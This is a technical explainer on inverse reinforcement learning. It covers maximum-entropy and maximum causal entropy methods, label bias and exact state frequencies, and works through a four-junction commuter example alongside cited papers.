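# Maximum-entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and their deep variants

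## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number that scores each step, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Maximum-entropy IRL, a family of methods that began in 2008, treats the person observed as a noisy optimiser, who usually but not always picks the better option. Economists had already spent two decades on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement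 Learning* that the two fields have arrived at similar mathematics.

Inferring a reward from behaviour is useful in practice because people can often do a task without being able to score it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down the weight on each factor.

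### A decision problem with four junctions

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A commuter's map has four states: Home, Market, Bridge and Office. Home to Market takes 4 minutes and Home to Bridge takes 10. From Market, the commuter can drive directly to Office in 14 minutes or to Bridge in 3. Bridge to Office takes 5. An action is a choice of road, and its reward is minus the minutes it takes. Every road here leads to its far end with certainty. If the bridge sometimes opened for ships, taking the road from Bridge to Office might instead have a 0.9 chance of reaching Office and a 0.1 chance of leaving the commuter at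 Bridge.

A path is one sequence of states and actions from start to end. This map has three paths, which take 12 minutes (through Market and Bridge), 15 minutes (through Bridge alone) and 18 minutes (through Market alone). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "always take the 12-minute route" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at Home. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. A γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite when the process never ends, but a commute ends, so γ can be 1 here.

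Value iteration finds the best policy. It gives every state a value, starting at zero, and then repeatedly applies one rule, the Bellman update:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a junction is the largest sum, over the roads leaving it, of a road's reward and the value of the place that road leads to. On the commuter's map, the values stop changing after three passes.

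| Pass | Bridge | Market | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | −5 | −8 | −7 |
| 3 | −5 | −8 | −12 |

The best policy is then to take the road that attains the maximum at each junction. Rawat and Rust explain that when γ is below 1, the procedure converges from any starting guess, because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Convergence is very slow when γ is close to 1.

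### Running the problem backwards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has the states, the actions, the model of the environment and a record of the demonstrator's paths, but not the reward. It must find the reward that best explains those paths. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives essentially this definition and also explains why a reward is more useful than copied behaviour. If the road from Market to Bridge closes, a copy of the commuter's turns is useless at that junction, but someone who knows that the commuter cares about travel time can replan and take the 15-minute route.

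If the reward is zero everywhere, all paths earn the same total, so whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour and gives no basis for predicting it.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and made it their central issue. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Bellman equation to derive the exact condition a reward must meet to fit the behaviour. If rewards depend only on the state, the current state's reward is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The chosen action must therefore lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. This condition is a set of inequalities that many rewards satisfy, including the zero reward, which turns each one into 0 ≥ 0.

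More sensible rewards fit the behaviour too. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and neither does adding the same constant at every step, provided the process never ends. (A commute does end, so a constant can change the choice. Adding 4 minutes to every road makes the 12-minute route, which uses three roads, slower than the 15-minute route, which uses two.) Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out a more serious ambiguity between rewards that differ only in states the demonstrator never visited. Such rewards fit all the evidence equally well but can lead to different choices in those states. More data of the same kind need not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem stays ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal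 behaviour. The later section on proofs covers which rewards an observer can tell apart.

### Features, and a guarantee that does without the reward

Most early methods narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that is, measured properties of a state or action:

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

The commuter's map has one feature, minutes, with weight −1. A fuller map would add tolls or left turns. How much the weighted-sum assumption restricts the reward depends on the list of features. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, a weighted sum can express any reward.

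The feature expectation μ(π) of a policy π is the average discounted total of each feature along the paths the policy produces. For "always take the 12-minute route" it is 12. Abbeel and Ng built their method on a simple fact about these totals. Write μ(D) for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose a policy π matches them. Then, for any weights w:

1. The expected reward of π is E[Σ γᵗ w · φ] = w · μ(π), because the weights come outside the average.
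2. By assumption μ(π) = μ(D), so w · μ(π) = w · μ(D).
3. By the same step as in line 1, w · μ(D) is the demonstrator's expected reward.

So the imitator gets the same reward as the demonstrator under the true weights, even though those weights are unknown. If the two vectors match only to within a distance ε, and w has length at most one, the rewards differ by at most ε.

The result held up in simulation. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where 30% of moves went astray, Abbeel and Ng came close to the demonstrator's performance with a few sample paths, far fewer than methods that copied actions directly needed. They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and their program recognisably reproduced each one. It put a negative weight on collisions for the "nice" driver and a positive one for the "nasty" driver, who was trying to hit other cars. But the demonstrator on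 the grid was optimal by construction, and the driving test had no true reward to check the weights against. Abbeel and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching feature expectations and that the method may not recover the true reward.

Matching the commuter's average travel time also means doing no better than the commuter. Suppose that on six mornings the commuter takes the 12-minute route three times, the 15-minute route twice and the 18-minute route once. The average is 14 minutes, so an imitator who matches it will also average 14, even though the 12-minute route was available every day.

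Many policies average 14 minutes. One takes the 12-minute route two times in three and the 18-minute route otherwise. Another takes the 12-minute route one time in three and the 15-minute route otherwise. Any blend of these two policies also averages 14. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made this their main criticism of feature matching in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When a demonstrator falls short of the optimum, only a mixture of optimal policies can match the demonstrator, many mixtures match equally well, and nobody had offered a reason to prefer one of them.

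### Maximum margins and the imperfect demonstrator

Early methods addressed degeneracy by preferring rewards under which the demonstrator does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. The zero reward gives a margin of zero, so any reward with a positive margin is preferred to it. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches among weights of length at most one for those that put the demonstrator furthest ahead of every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is negligible.

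In the commuter example, the algorithm starts from the 18-minute route. With a weight of −1 per minute, the commuter's average of 14 minutes scores 4 higher than that route. The best policy for this weight is the 12-minute route, which joins the list. Now any negative weight scores the commuter below the 12-minute route, and any positive weight scores the commuter below the 18-minute route, so the largest possible margin is zero, at a weight of zero. The algorithm stops without a useful reward and mixes the two policies to match the average of 14. The mixture still satisfies the guarantee, but it never takes the 15-minute route, which the commuter chose on two mornings out of six.

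*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses a less strict version. Each demonstrated path should outscore every rival by a margin that grows with how different the rival is, but falling short incurs a penalty instead of being ruled out. The penalty is the amount by which the best rival, after its margin is added to its score, beats the demonstrated path. The method picks the weights that minimise the total penalty plus a term that keeps the weights small.

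The six mornings show how this method handles mistakes. Let v be the penalty the learner assigns to a three-minute delay, and give any route other than the one taken a bonus of 1. For v between 0 and 1, each morning on the 12-minute route adds a loss of 1 − v, each morning on the 15-minute route adds 1 + v, and the morning on the 18-minute route adds 1 + 2v. The total loss is 6 + v, which is smallest at v = 0 (negative values of v give a larger total). The inferred penalty for delay is therefore zero, even though the commuter took the fastest route more often than any other. If one of the 15-minute mornings had been on the 12-minute route instead, the total would be 6 − v and the best v would be about 1, so a single morning can change the inferred preference for saving time from absent to strong.

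As Ziebart and colleagues point out, this method works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that this happens often, since people err and the features never capture everything a person cares about. Ratliff and colleagues, however, set out to reproduce behaviour and took no view on whether a true reward existed. Their demonstrations were routes that an expert had laid out for a mobile robot over aerial maps. The learned routes often matched the expert's well on ground held back from training. Careful routes from an expert are close to the best case for a margin, unlike six ordinary mornings.

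### Putting probabilities on mistakes

The alternative is to assign each mistake a probability. Suppose a hurried commuter would take the 12-, 15- and 18-minute routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while an indifferent one would take each with probability one third. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data under that hypothesis. For the six mornings, it is 0.6³ × 0.3² × 0.1, or about 0.0019, if the commuter is hurried, and (1/3)⁶, or about 0.0014, if the commuter is indifferent. Maximum likelihood means choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which here is that the commuter is hurried.

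A Bayesian keeps both hypotheses. She starts with a prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the results to add to one, which gives the posterior. The six mornings would raise a 50% prior that the commuter is hurried to 59%, and a 25% prior to only 32%. Bayesian IRL does this over whole reward functions, so when many rewards fit the behaviour, it spreads probability across them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Gleave and Toyer consider this its great advantage, but add that it is hard to scale and that, as of 2022, researchers had made it work only in fairly simple environments.

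Either way, the learner needs the probabilities, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 came from nowhere. Entropy offers a way to choose them. The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to adopt the highest-entropy distribution consistent with what one knows. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to paths. The learner knows the demonstrator's average features, and the highest-entropy distribution that matches them makes some paths more probable than others only as far as those averages require.

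For a commuter who averages 14 minutes, the maximum-entropy distribution gives the three routes probabilities of 0.514, 0.305 and 0.181. Its entropy is 1.46 bits, against 0.92 for either of the two-route mixtures above. Each extra three minutes divides a route's probability by about 1.69. The 2008 method starts from this exponential pattern.

Gleave and Toyer mention a firmer justification for maximum entropy than the slogan "show no unwarranted preference". It treats prediction as a game. A forecaster announces probabilities for the three routes. An adversary then picks the commuter's true route probabilities, subject only to the 14-minute average. The forecaster's log loss is −log₂ of the probability she gave to the route the commuter takes. The maximum-entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

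On the commuter's map, the log loss under the maximum-entropy forecast rises by the same amount with every extra minute, so its average depends only on the average number of minutes. The adversary has fixed that average at 14, so the forecaster's expected loss is 1.46 bits whatever the adversary does. If she announces any other forecast, the adversary can adopt the maximum-entropy distribution as the commuter's true habits, and her expected loss then exceeds 1.46 bits. For example, the mixture of the 12- and 18-minute routes gives the 15-minute route zero probability, so a forecaster who announces it has an infinite loss the first time the commuter takes that route.

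This shows that the forecast is safe but not that it is accurate, since commuters are not adversaries and may err in a different pattern. The forecast also depends on what counts as a separate path. If we redraw the map to split the 18-minute route into two equally fast carriageways, maximum entropy over the four paths gives 18-minute journeys a combined probability of 0.213 instead of 0.181, even though the commuter's behaviour hasn't changed.

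## A demonstrator who prefers better paths exponentially: the 2008 model

The exponential pattern in the commuter's route probabilities is general. Whenever the learner knows only the demonstrator's average features, maximum entropy makes each path's probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Ziebart and colleagues interpret that sum as the path's reward, and their method, MaxEnt IRL, finds the weights. Researchers still build on MaxEnt IRL. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it rather than margin-based, Bayesian or adversarial methods, partly because MaxEnt IRL doesn't assume that the demonstrator acts optimally.

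### Deriving the exponential

Write τ for a path, φ(τ) for the total of each feature along it, and μ(D), as before, for the demonstrator's average totals. Assume for now that every action has a certain outcome. The learner wants the path probabilities p(τ) with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to two constraints: the average features must equal μ(D), and the probabilities must add to one. (Natural logarithms change the unit of entropy but not the answer.)

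The usual way to maximise something under constraints is to add each constraint to the objective, times an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier, and then look for the point where all the slopes are zero. With multipliers w for the features and λ for the total probability:

1. The objective becomes −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + w · (Σ p(τ) φ(τ) − μ(D)) + λ (Σ p(τ) − 1).
2. Setting its slope with respect to one path's probability to zero gives −ln p(τ) − 1 + w · φ(τ) + λ = 0.
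3. Therefore p(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) × exp(λ − 1), and the second factor is the same for every path.
4. Since the probabilities add to one, that factor must be 1 / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · φ(τ)) over all paths.

The result is the model's central formula:

P(τ | w) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w)

Entropy is strictly concave (it has a single peak), so no other distribution does as well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features because the constraints are averages of those features. The derivation does not assume that the demonstrator has a reward.

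Under this formula, two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e, or about 2.72, times as likely. With a weight of −1 per minute, routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes have exponentiated rewards in the ratio 1 to 0.368 to 0.135. Their probabilities are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the expected journey time is 10.42 minutes.

### The partition function

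The partition function Z(w) sums the exponential terms of all paths, so each path's probability depends on every other path. If a new 10-minute route opens, its term increases the sum and the probability of each old route falls.

Because paths compete for probability, the model can also be used to infer which places are forbidden. Forbidding a place removes every path through it from Z, which makes the remaining paths more probable. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) use this to infer forbidden cells on a grid, by looking for cells that no demonstrator entered and whose removal raises the probability of the observed paths. On a 6 by 6 grid, their program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary ground that the demonstrators had no reason to cross.

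Z also helps to predict where someone is going. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to be heading for Market or Office, and she sets off on the road to Market. Under the weight that fits her six mornings, the probability of starting this way is 1 if she is going to Market and 0.695 if she is going to Office. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is going to Market is 1 / 1.695, or 59%. Ziebart and colleagues do this calculation for whole cities, where the probability of a partial route is a ratio of two sums over paths.

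A network with loops has infinitely many paths, because a driver can always go round once more, so the sum can be infinite. Suppose a junction next to the destination has two one-minute loops that both lead back to it. At a weight of −1 per minute, each extra minute of looping doubles the number of paths and multiplies each path's exponential by 0.37. The total contribution is therefore multiplied by 2 × 0.37 = 0.74 each time, and the sum converges to about 3.8 times the contribution of the path with no loops. At a weight of −0.30, each path's exponential is multiplied by 0.74 instead, so the total contribution grows by a factor of 2 × 0.74 = 1.48 each time and the sum is infinite, even though the weight still penalizes every minute.

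Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen when the process has no time limit and no discounting, but that weights fitted to a set of finished journeys always give a finite sum. Where the sum is finite, long detours may contribute little to it. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) gives an example of a small looped network in which paths with two or more loops have a combined probability of 0.0009. For their own road network, Ziebart and colleagues summed only over a class of reasonably good paths, which was faster and excluded most loops.

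### Fitting the weights

Maximum entropy gives the form of the distribution, and the weights still have to make its averages match the data. Maximum likelihood finds exactly those weights. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrated paths is

L(w) = w · μ(D) − ln Z(w)

The slope of the first term is μ(D). The slope of ln Z(w) is the sum of φ(τ) exp(w · φ(τ)) over all paths, divided by Z(w), and that is the average of the features under the model. Calling this average μ(w), the gradient is

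∇L(w) = μ(D) − μ(w)

or observed features minus expected features. It is zero when the two match, which is the constraint that the derivation started from. Rawat and Rust note that this equivalence between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood holds for exponential distributions in general, well beyond IRL. Matching also brings back Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the imitator earns as much as the demonstrator under any weights on the same features.

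The second derivative of L is minus the variance of the features under the model, so L is concave, and a learner following the gradient can't get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

Suppose that observed drivers average 10.8 minutes on the three routes. The learner starts at −1 and repeatedly adds the gradient to the weight.

| Step | Weight per minute | Expected minutes | Observed minus expected |
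|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 10.42 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.62 | 10.61 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −0.43 | 10.72 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.35 | 10.77 | 0.03 |
| Limit | −0.30 | 10.80 | 0 |

At the limit the three routes have probabilities of 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, so these drivers favour the fastest route only weakly. If they had averaged 11 minutes, as someone choosing at random would, the weight would be zero. If they had always taken the 10-minute route, no finite weight would fit, and the learner would push the weight towards minus infinity.

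Real data are samples, so the observed averages are slightly wrong. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the number of journeys needed to estimate them well grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also cite a result that allowing for this uncertainty amounts to penalising large weights, which would keep a weight from growing without limit when a driver never errs in a small sample.

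### What a weight of −0.30 means

The model has no separate setting for noise. A weight of −0.30 fits a driver who loses 0.30 units of reward per minute and has the standard amount of noise, but it fits equally well a driver who loses a full unit per minute and has 3.3 times as much noise. Both would take the three routes with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from their routes whether these drivers care less about time than drivers with a weight of −1 or just choose more noisily. With minutes as the only feature, the weight is best understood as a measure of noise.

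With several features, the ratios between weights are more informative. If a minute of driving has a weight of −0.30 and a left turn has a weight of −0.15, a left turn is as bad as half a minute of driving, however noisy the driver's choices are. Ziebart and colleagues therefore converted the road preferences they learned into seconds.

The model also treats the effects of anything the features leave out as noise. Suppose 60% of the drivers always take the 10-minute route and the other 40% always take the 12-minute route because it passes their children's school. The average is again 10.8 minutes and the fitted weight is again −0.30. The model then puts 32% of journeys on the 11-minute route, which nobody takes, and treats two groups of consistent drivers as one group that chooses partly at random.

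One remedy is to add a feature for the school. Another is to assume the data come from several kinds of demonstrator. Shah and colleagues alternate between two steps. They estimate the probability that each path came from each kind of demonstrator, then update each kind's weights with the usual gradient, counting each path in proportion to that probability. Their simulated data were 20 unlabelled paths, half from a demonstrator who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks.

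### Summing over paths without listing them

Computing the gradient requires the expected features, which involve a sum over all paths. Listing the paths quickly becomes impractical. With 20 junctions in a row and two roads from each to the next, there are more than a million paths but only 40 roads. Ziebart and colleagues therefore compute the sum junction by junction in their Algorithm 1.

The backward pass starts at the destination and computes a partition function for every junction, which is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. The destination's value is 1. To get the value of any other junction, the pass multiplies each outgoing road's exponentiated reward by the value at the road's far end, then adds the products. The commuter's six mornings average 14 minutes, which gives a fitted weight of −0.174 per minute.

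| Junction | Contribution of each road out | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Office | none (destination) | 1 |
| Bridge | to Office: 0.4186 × 1 | 0.4186 |
| Market | to Office: 0.0873; to Bridge: 0.5931 × 0.4186 = 0.2483 | 0.3356 |
| Home | to Market: 0.4983 × 0.3356 = 0.1672; to Bridge: 0.1753 × 0.4186 = 0.0734 | 0.2406 |

The probability that the commuter takes a road is that road's share of its junction's total. From Home she goes to Market with probability 0.1672 / 0.2406 = 0.695, and from Market she goes to Bridge with probability 0.2483 / 0.3356 = 0.740. Multiplying the two gives 0.514 for the 12-minute route, the same as applying maximum entropy to the three whole routes.

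The forward pass starts at Home with probability 1 and passes that probability along the roads. Market receives 0.695. Bridge receives 0.305 directly and 0.514 through Market, for a total of 0.819. Multiplying each road's minutes by the probability that the commuter uses it and adding the results gives 14.0 expected minutes. That equals the observed average, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops. At any other weight, the learner would adjust the weight and run both passes again. A later section covers how much computation this repetition takes in large problems.

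The original algorithm assigns rewards to states instead of actions, and each state in the road network is a stretch of road. The printed version starts the backward pass with a 1 at every state. Osa and colleagues put the 1 only at the terminal state, as in the table above, so that unfinished journeys don't count.

Transport economists reached the same recursion through their recursive logit model, in which a driver chooses one road at a time, taking into account the value of what lies beyond it. According to Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, the two models share one recursion under stated assumptions, and on a road network with a fixed destination it gives a probability for every complete path. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) describes how a path's probability factors into the probabilities of its individual roads, and how the logit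 formula still holds when loops make the number of paths infinite.

### Label bias

A rival approach assigned probabilities directly to actions. In the Bayesian methods of 2007, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which is calculated by assuming that the demonstrator behaves optimally from then on. These methods distribute probability differently from the 2008 model, despite their apparent similarity.

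Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths from A to B. Paths 1 and 2 leave A on the same road and divide later, while path 3 leaves on its own road. In the action-based model, the two roads out of A are equally good, so each gets 50%, and paths 1 and 2 then get 25% each. In the path model, each path gets a third. The shared road leads to two paths, so its partition function is twice that of the other road, and the driver takes it two-thirds of the time.

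The action-based model favours paths with fewer turnings. Researchers who label sequences, such as the words of a sentence, had already met this problem and named it label bias. If the three roads leave B separately, the model gives each path a probability of one third for a driver making the return trip, although the roads have not changed.

The action-based model can even make a worse path the most likely one. If paths 1 and 2 take 10 minutes each, path 3 takes 10.5, and the weight is −1 per minute, the action-based model gives path 3 a probability of 0.38 and the faster paths 0.31 each. The path model gives path 3 a probability of 0.23 and the faster paths 0.38 each.

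Label bias can distort the rewards that IRL learns, because IRL infers rewards from probabilities. Suppose that drivers split equally over three equally fast paths. With equal rewards, an action-based model assigns 50% probability to path 3, but only 33% of drivers take it, so fitting the model gives path 3 a penalty of 0.69 units of reward. At a weight of −1 per minute, that is equivalent to a 41-second delay that doesn't exist. Ziebart and colleagues add that the objective for fitting the action-based model can have several separate optima. On their taxi records, the path model also predicted unseen routes slightly better.

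Rawat and Rust trace the bias to the values used to choose actions. The action-based model scores a road by the best path beyond it, whereas Algorithm 1's backward pass counts every path beyond it. Choosing one action at a time does not in itself cause the bias, since Algorithm 1 also produces action probabilities.

Counting every path can also cause errors. If drivers split 50, 25 and 25, the path model assigns path 3 an imaginary advantage of 0.69. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people divide evenly among paths or among the options they first notice. They asked 80 people recruited online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more paths on the right that were just as short. The exponential path model predicts that the share going left would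 fall to 23%, but 41% went left.

Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's exponential by a measure of how many paths are similar to it, which in this case predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the exponential model's prediction but not from theirs. The experiment used a single drawing with a handful of visible options, and a driver in a city faces a very different choice. Still, it suggests that equal thirds is a good prediction only when the three paths are distinct. Real routes overlap heavily, and Tran and colleagues list several corrections that transport researchers have developed for this reason. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in the last block, the "biased" answer of 50, 25 and 25 may be closer to what people do.

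### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

So far, the model has assumed that each action always leads to the same next state. If the bridge sometimes opens for ships, a path depends on chance as well as on choices. Ziebart and colleagues extend the model to this case by supposing that the next state after every possible action is settled in advance. Given one such set of outcomes, the problem is deterministic and the exponential formula applies. The probability of a path is then an average over all possible sets of outcomes, each with its own partition function.

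Computing that average is generally out of reach. The 2008 paper replaces it with a simpler formula:

P(τ | w) ≈ exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w) × Π p(s′ | s, a)

The last term is the product of the probabilities of all the moves along the path. The bridge road contributes a factor of 0.9 if the commuter crosses at the first attempt and 0.1 × 0.9 if she has to wait once. The approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes. Osa and colleagues regard the resulting bias as one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks, because the formula treats the demonstrator as if she could partly choose the random outcomes.

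Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula without the approximation. Among the path distributions that match the demonstrator's features, they look for the one closest to the distribution produced by the environment alone, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This gives the formula a clean mathematical basis but doesn't make it a better description of people, since the search still includes distributions that no choice of actions could produce.

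### Exact frequencies

Snoswell and colleagues also found that Algorithm 1 only approximates the expected features of this formula when outcomes are random. The same is true of a version revised in 2010 and of most code available online, which follows the published algorithms. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published algorithms are approximate.

Their counterexample is an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. In the simplest case, there are two states, a good one with reward ln 3 (about 1.1) and another with reward 0, and each path consists of two visits, each decided by a separate fair coin flip. Under the formula, each visit to the good state triples a path's probability, so the four possible paths have probabilities of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and the expected number of visits to the good state is 1.5. The forward pass of Algorithm 1 uses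 the coin's probabilities, so it gives an expected 1 visit whatever the rewards are. The resulting gradient is therefore not the gradient of the likelihood that the learner is trying to maximise.

The exact algorithm keeps two running sums for each state and time step, one over every way of arriving there and one over every way of continuing. Both include the rewards and the transition probabilities. Their product, divided by Z, is the probability of being in that state at that time. In the example, the sum for arriving at the good state in the first step is ½ × 3 = 1.5, the sum for continuing from it is ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, and Z is 4, so the probability is 1.5 × 2 / 4 = 0.75. The probability of being in the good state at the second step is also 0.75.

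Demonstrations of different lengths would require a separate set of sums for each length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding an artificial state with zero reward, which a finished path enters and never leaves, so that all paths have the same length.

They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a standard test problem with a 4 by 4 grid where moves often slip in an unintended direction. The demonstrations were 50 paths from an optimal policy. They scored each learned reward by computing the best policy for it and adding up, over all states, how much less true reward that policy earned than the best possible one. Over 50 repetitions, the exact algorithm's mean error was 55.2, against 634.0 for the 2008 algorithm and 596.7 for the 2010 version. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations was −133 with the exact algorithm, −336 with the 2008 algorithm and −365 with the 2010 version.

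The difference in error is stronger evidence than the difference in likelihood, because the exact algorithm maximises likelihood directly and should win on that measure. But the comparison covers only one small grid with an optimal demonstrator, so it does not show how much exactness helps when the demonstrator errs. The exact algorithm also follows the 2008 formula, which can be unrealistic. In the coin example, a real demonstrator would visit the good state once in two steps on average, as Algorithm 1 predicts, because nobody can influence a fair coin.

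Even the exact algorithm's error on FrozenLake did not fall to zero as the number of demonstrations grew. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to chance, since even the optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When they kept only the successful attempts, which resemble those of a demonstrator who could choose the random outcomes of her moves, the error fell to zero.

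## When outcomes are random: maximum causal entropy

The 2008 formula treats a commuter as if she had some control over whether a ship is coming, when she can only choose whether to head for the bridge. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced it with a method that still selects the most random behaviour matching the demonstrator's average features, but counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this method, maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL), the most popular formulation of IRL.

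### The randomness a driver controls

Suppose two roads leave a junction. The first always leads to the same place, and the second leads to one of two places with even odds. If a driver takes the second road with probability q, her path has two sources of randomness: her choice, and the coin flip that follows when she picks the second road. Gleave and Toyer use the chain rule for entropy to make the same split for paths of any length:

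H(path) = Σ H(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + Σ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The first sum is the transition entropy, the randomness that the environment adds after each action. The second is the causal entropy, the randomness of each action given the state in which the driver chose it. (With discounting, each term also carries a factor of γ to the power t.)

With no features to match, the distribution with the highest path entropy gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. The driver then takes the uncertain road two times in three, although there is no evidence that she prefers it. The path entropy is 1.10 nats, of which 0.64 comes from her choice and 0.46 from the coin. Causal entropy counts only the part from her choice, so maximising it gives each road a probability of one half.

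When the roads also have rewards, transition entropy works like a bonus for uncertainty. A fair coin flip has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The weight that fits the commuter's six mornings is −0.174 per minute, so a model that maximised path entropy would treat a road that ends in a coin flip as four minutes quicker than it is.

Another candidate is the entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones. At this junction it is zero, because the driver's final location reveals which road she took. Ziebart and colleagues point out that knowing the later states cannot increase uncertainty about the actions, so this entropy never exceeds the causal entropy. Because it assumes the later states are known, it suits labelling a finished sentence but not predicting a driver's next turn.

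### A shortcut with even odds

Gleave and Toyer's RiskyPath example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), shows how far the 2008 formula can go wrong. A safe route takes two steps and always reaches a goal worth 1. A one-step shortcut reaches the goal half the time and a state worth −100 the other half, so without discounting it is worth −49.5 on average.

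The 2008 formula gives each path a score equal to the exponential of its reward times the probability of its random moves:

- The safe route scores e¹ = 2.72.
- The shortcut with good luck scores ½ × e¹ = 1.36.
- The shortcut with bad luck scores ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

The shortcut's share is 1.36 / 4.08, or one third. MCE IRL averages the shortcut's outcomes before taking the exponential, so it compares e¹ with e⁻⁴⁹·⁵ and gives the shortcut a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰·⁵, or 1.2 × 10⁻²².

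The entropy bonus for a coin flip can't account for this gap, since adding 0.69 to −49.5 still leaves the shortcut with a very low value. The larger problem is that the 2008 formula also lets the demonstrator change the odds. Ziebart and colleagues describe her as "paying" for the next state she wants, with a penalty of minus the log of its probability. Here the penalty for guaranteed good luck is 0.69, which makes the shortcut worth 0.31 instead of −49.5. So the formula predicts that she takes the shortcut on a third of her trips and almost never has bad luck.

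If the shortcut gave a reward of 5 when the coin flip succeeded, the formula would give the lucky path a probability of 96%. No policy can make that path more likely than 50%, because the coin is fair. Gleave and Toyer add that with enough discounting, the formula favours the shortcut even in the original example, because the safe route's reward comes a step later. If discounting applies only to that second step, this happens when γ is below 0.31.

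The error carries over to the rewards a learner infers. Suppose a demonstrator takes the shortcut once in a hundred trips, and the learner knows the goal is worth 1 but not how bad the other outcome is. Under MCE IRL, the safe route must be worth ln 99 ≈ 4.6 more than the shortcut, which implies a penalty of 8.2. The 2008 formula can't fit this behaviour, since even an infinite penalty leaves the shortcut with a probability of one third. If the learner uses this formula to match the 0.5% of trips that end badly, it infers a penalty of 3.2 and still expects the shortcut on 34% of trips.

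*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, had already called the 2008 treatment of random outcomes approximate and moved the average over next states inside the exponential. However, its printed recursion averages the partition function, whereas the 2010 paper averages the logarithm of the partition function. The logarithm is the right quantity because it is in the same units as the reward.

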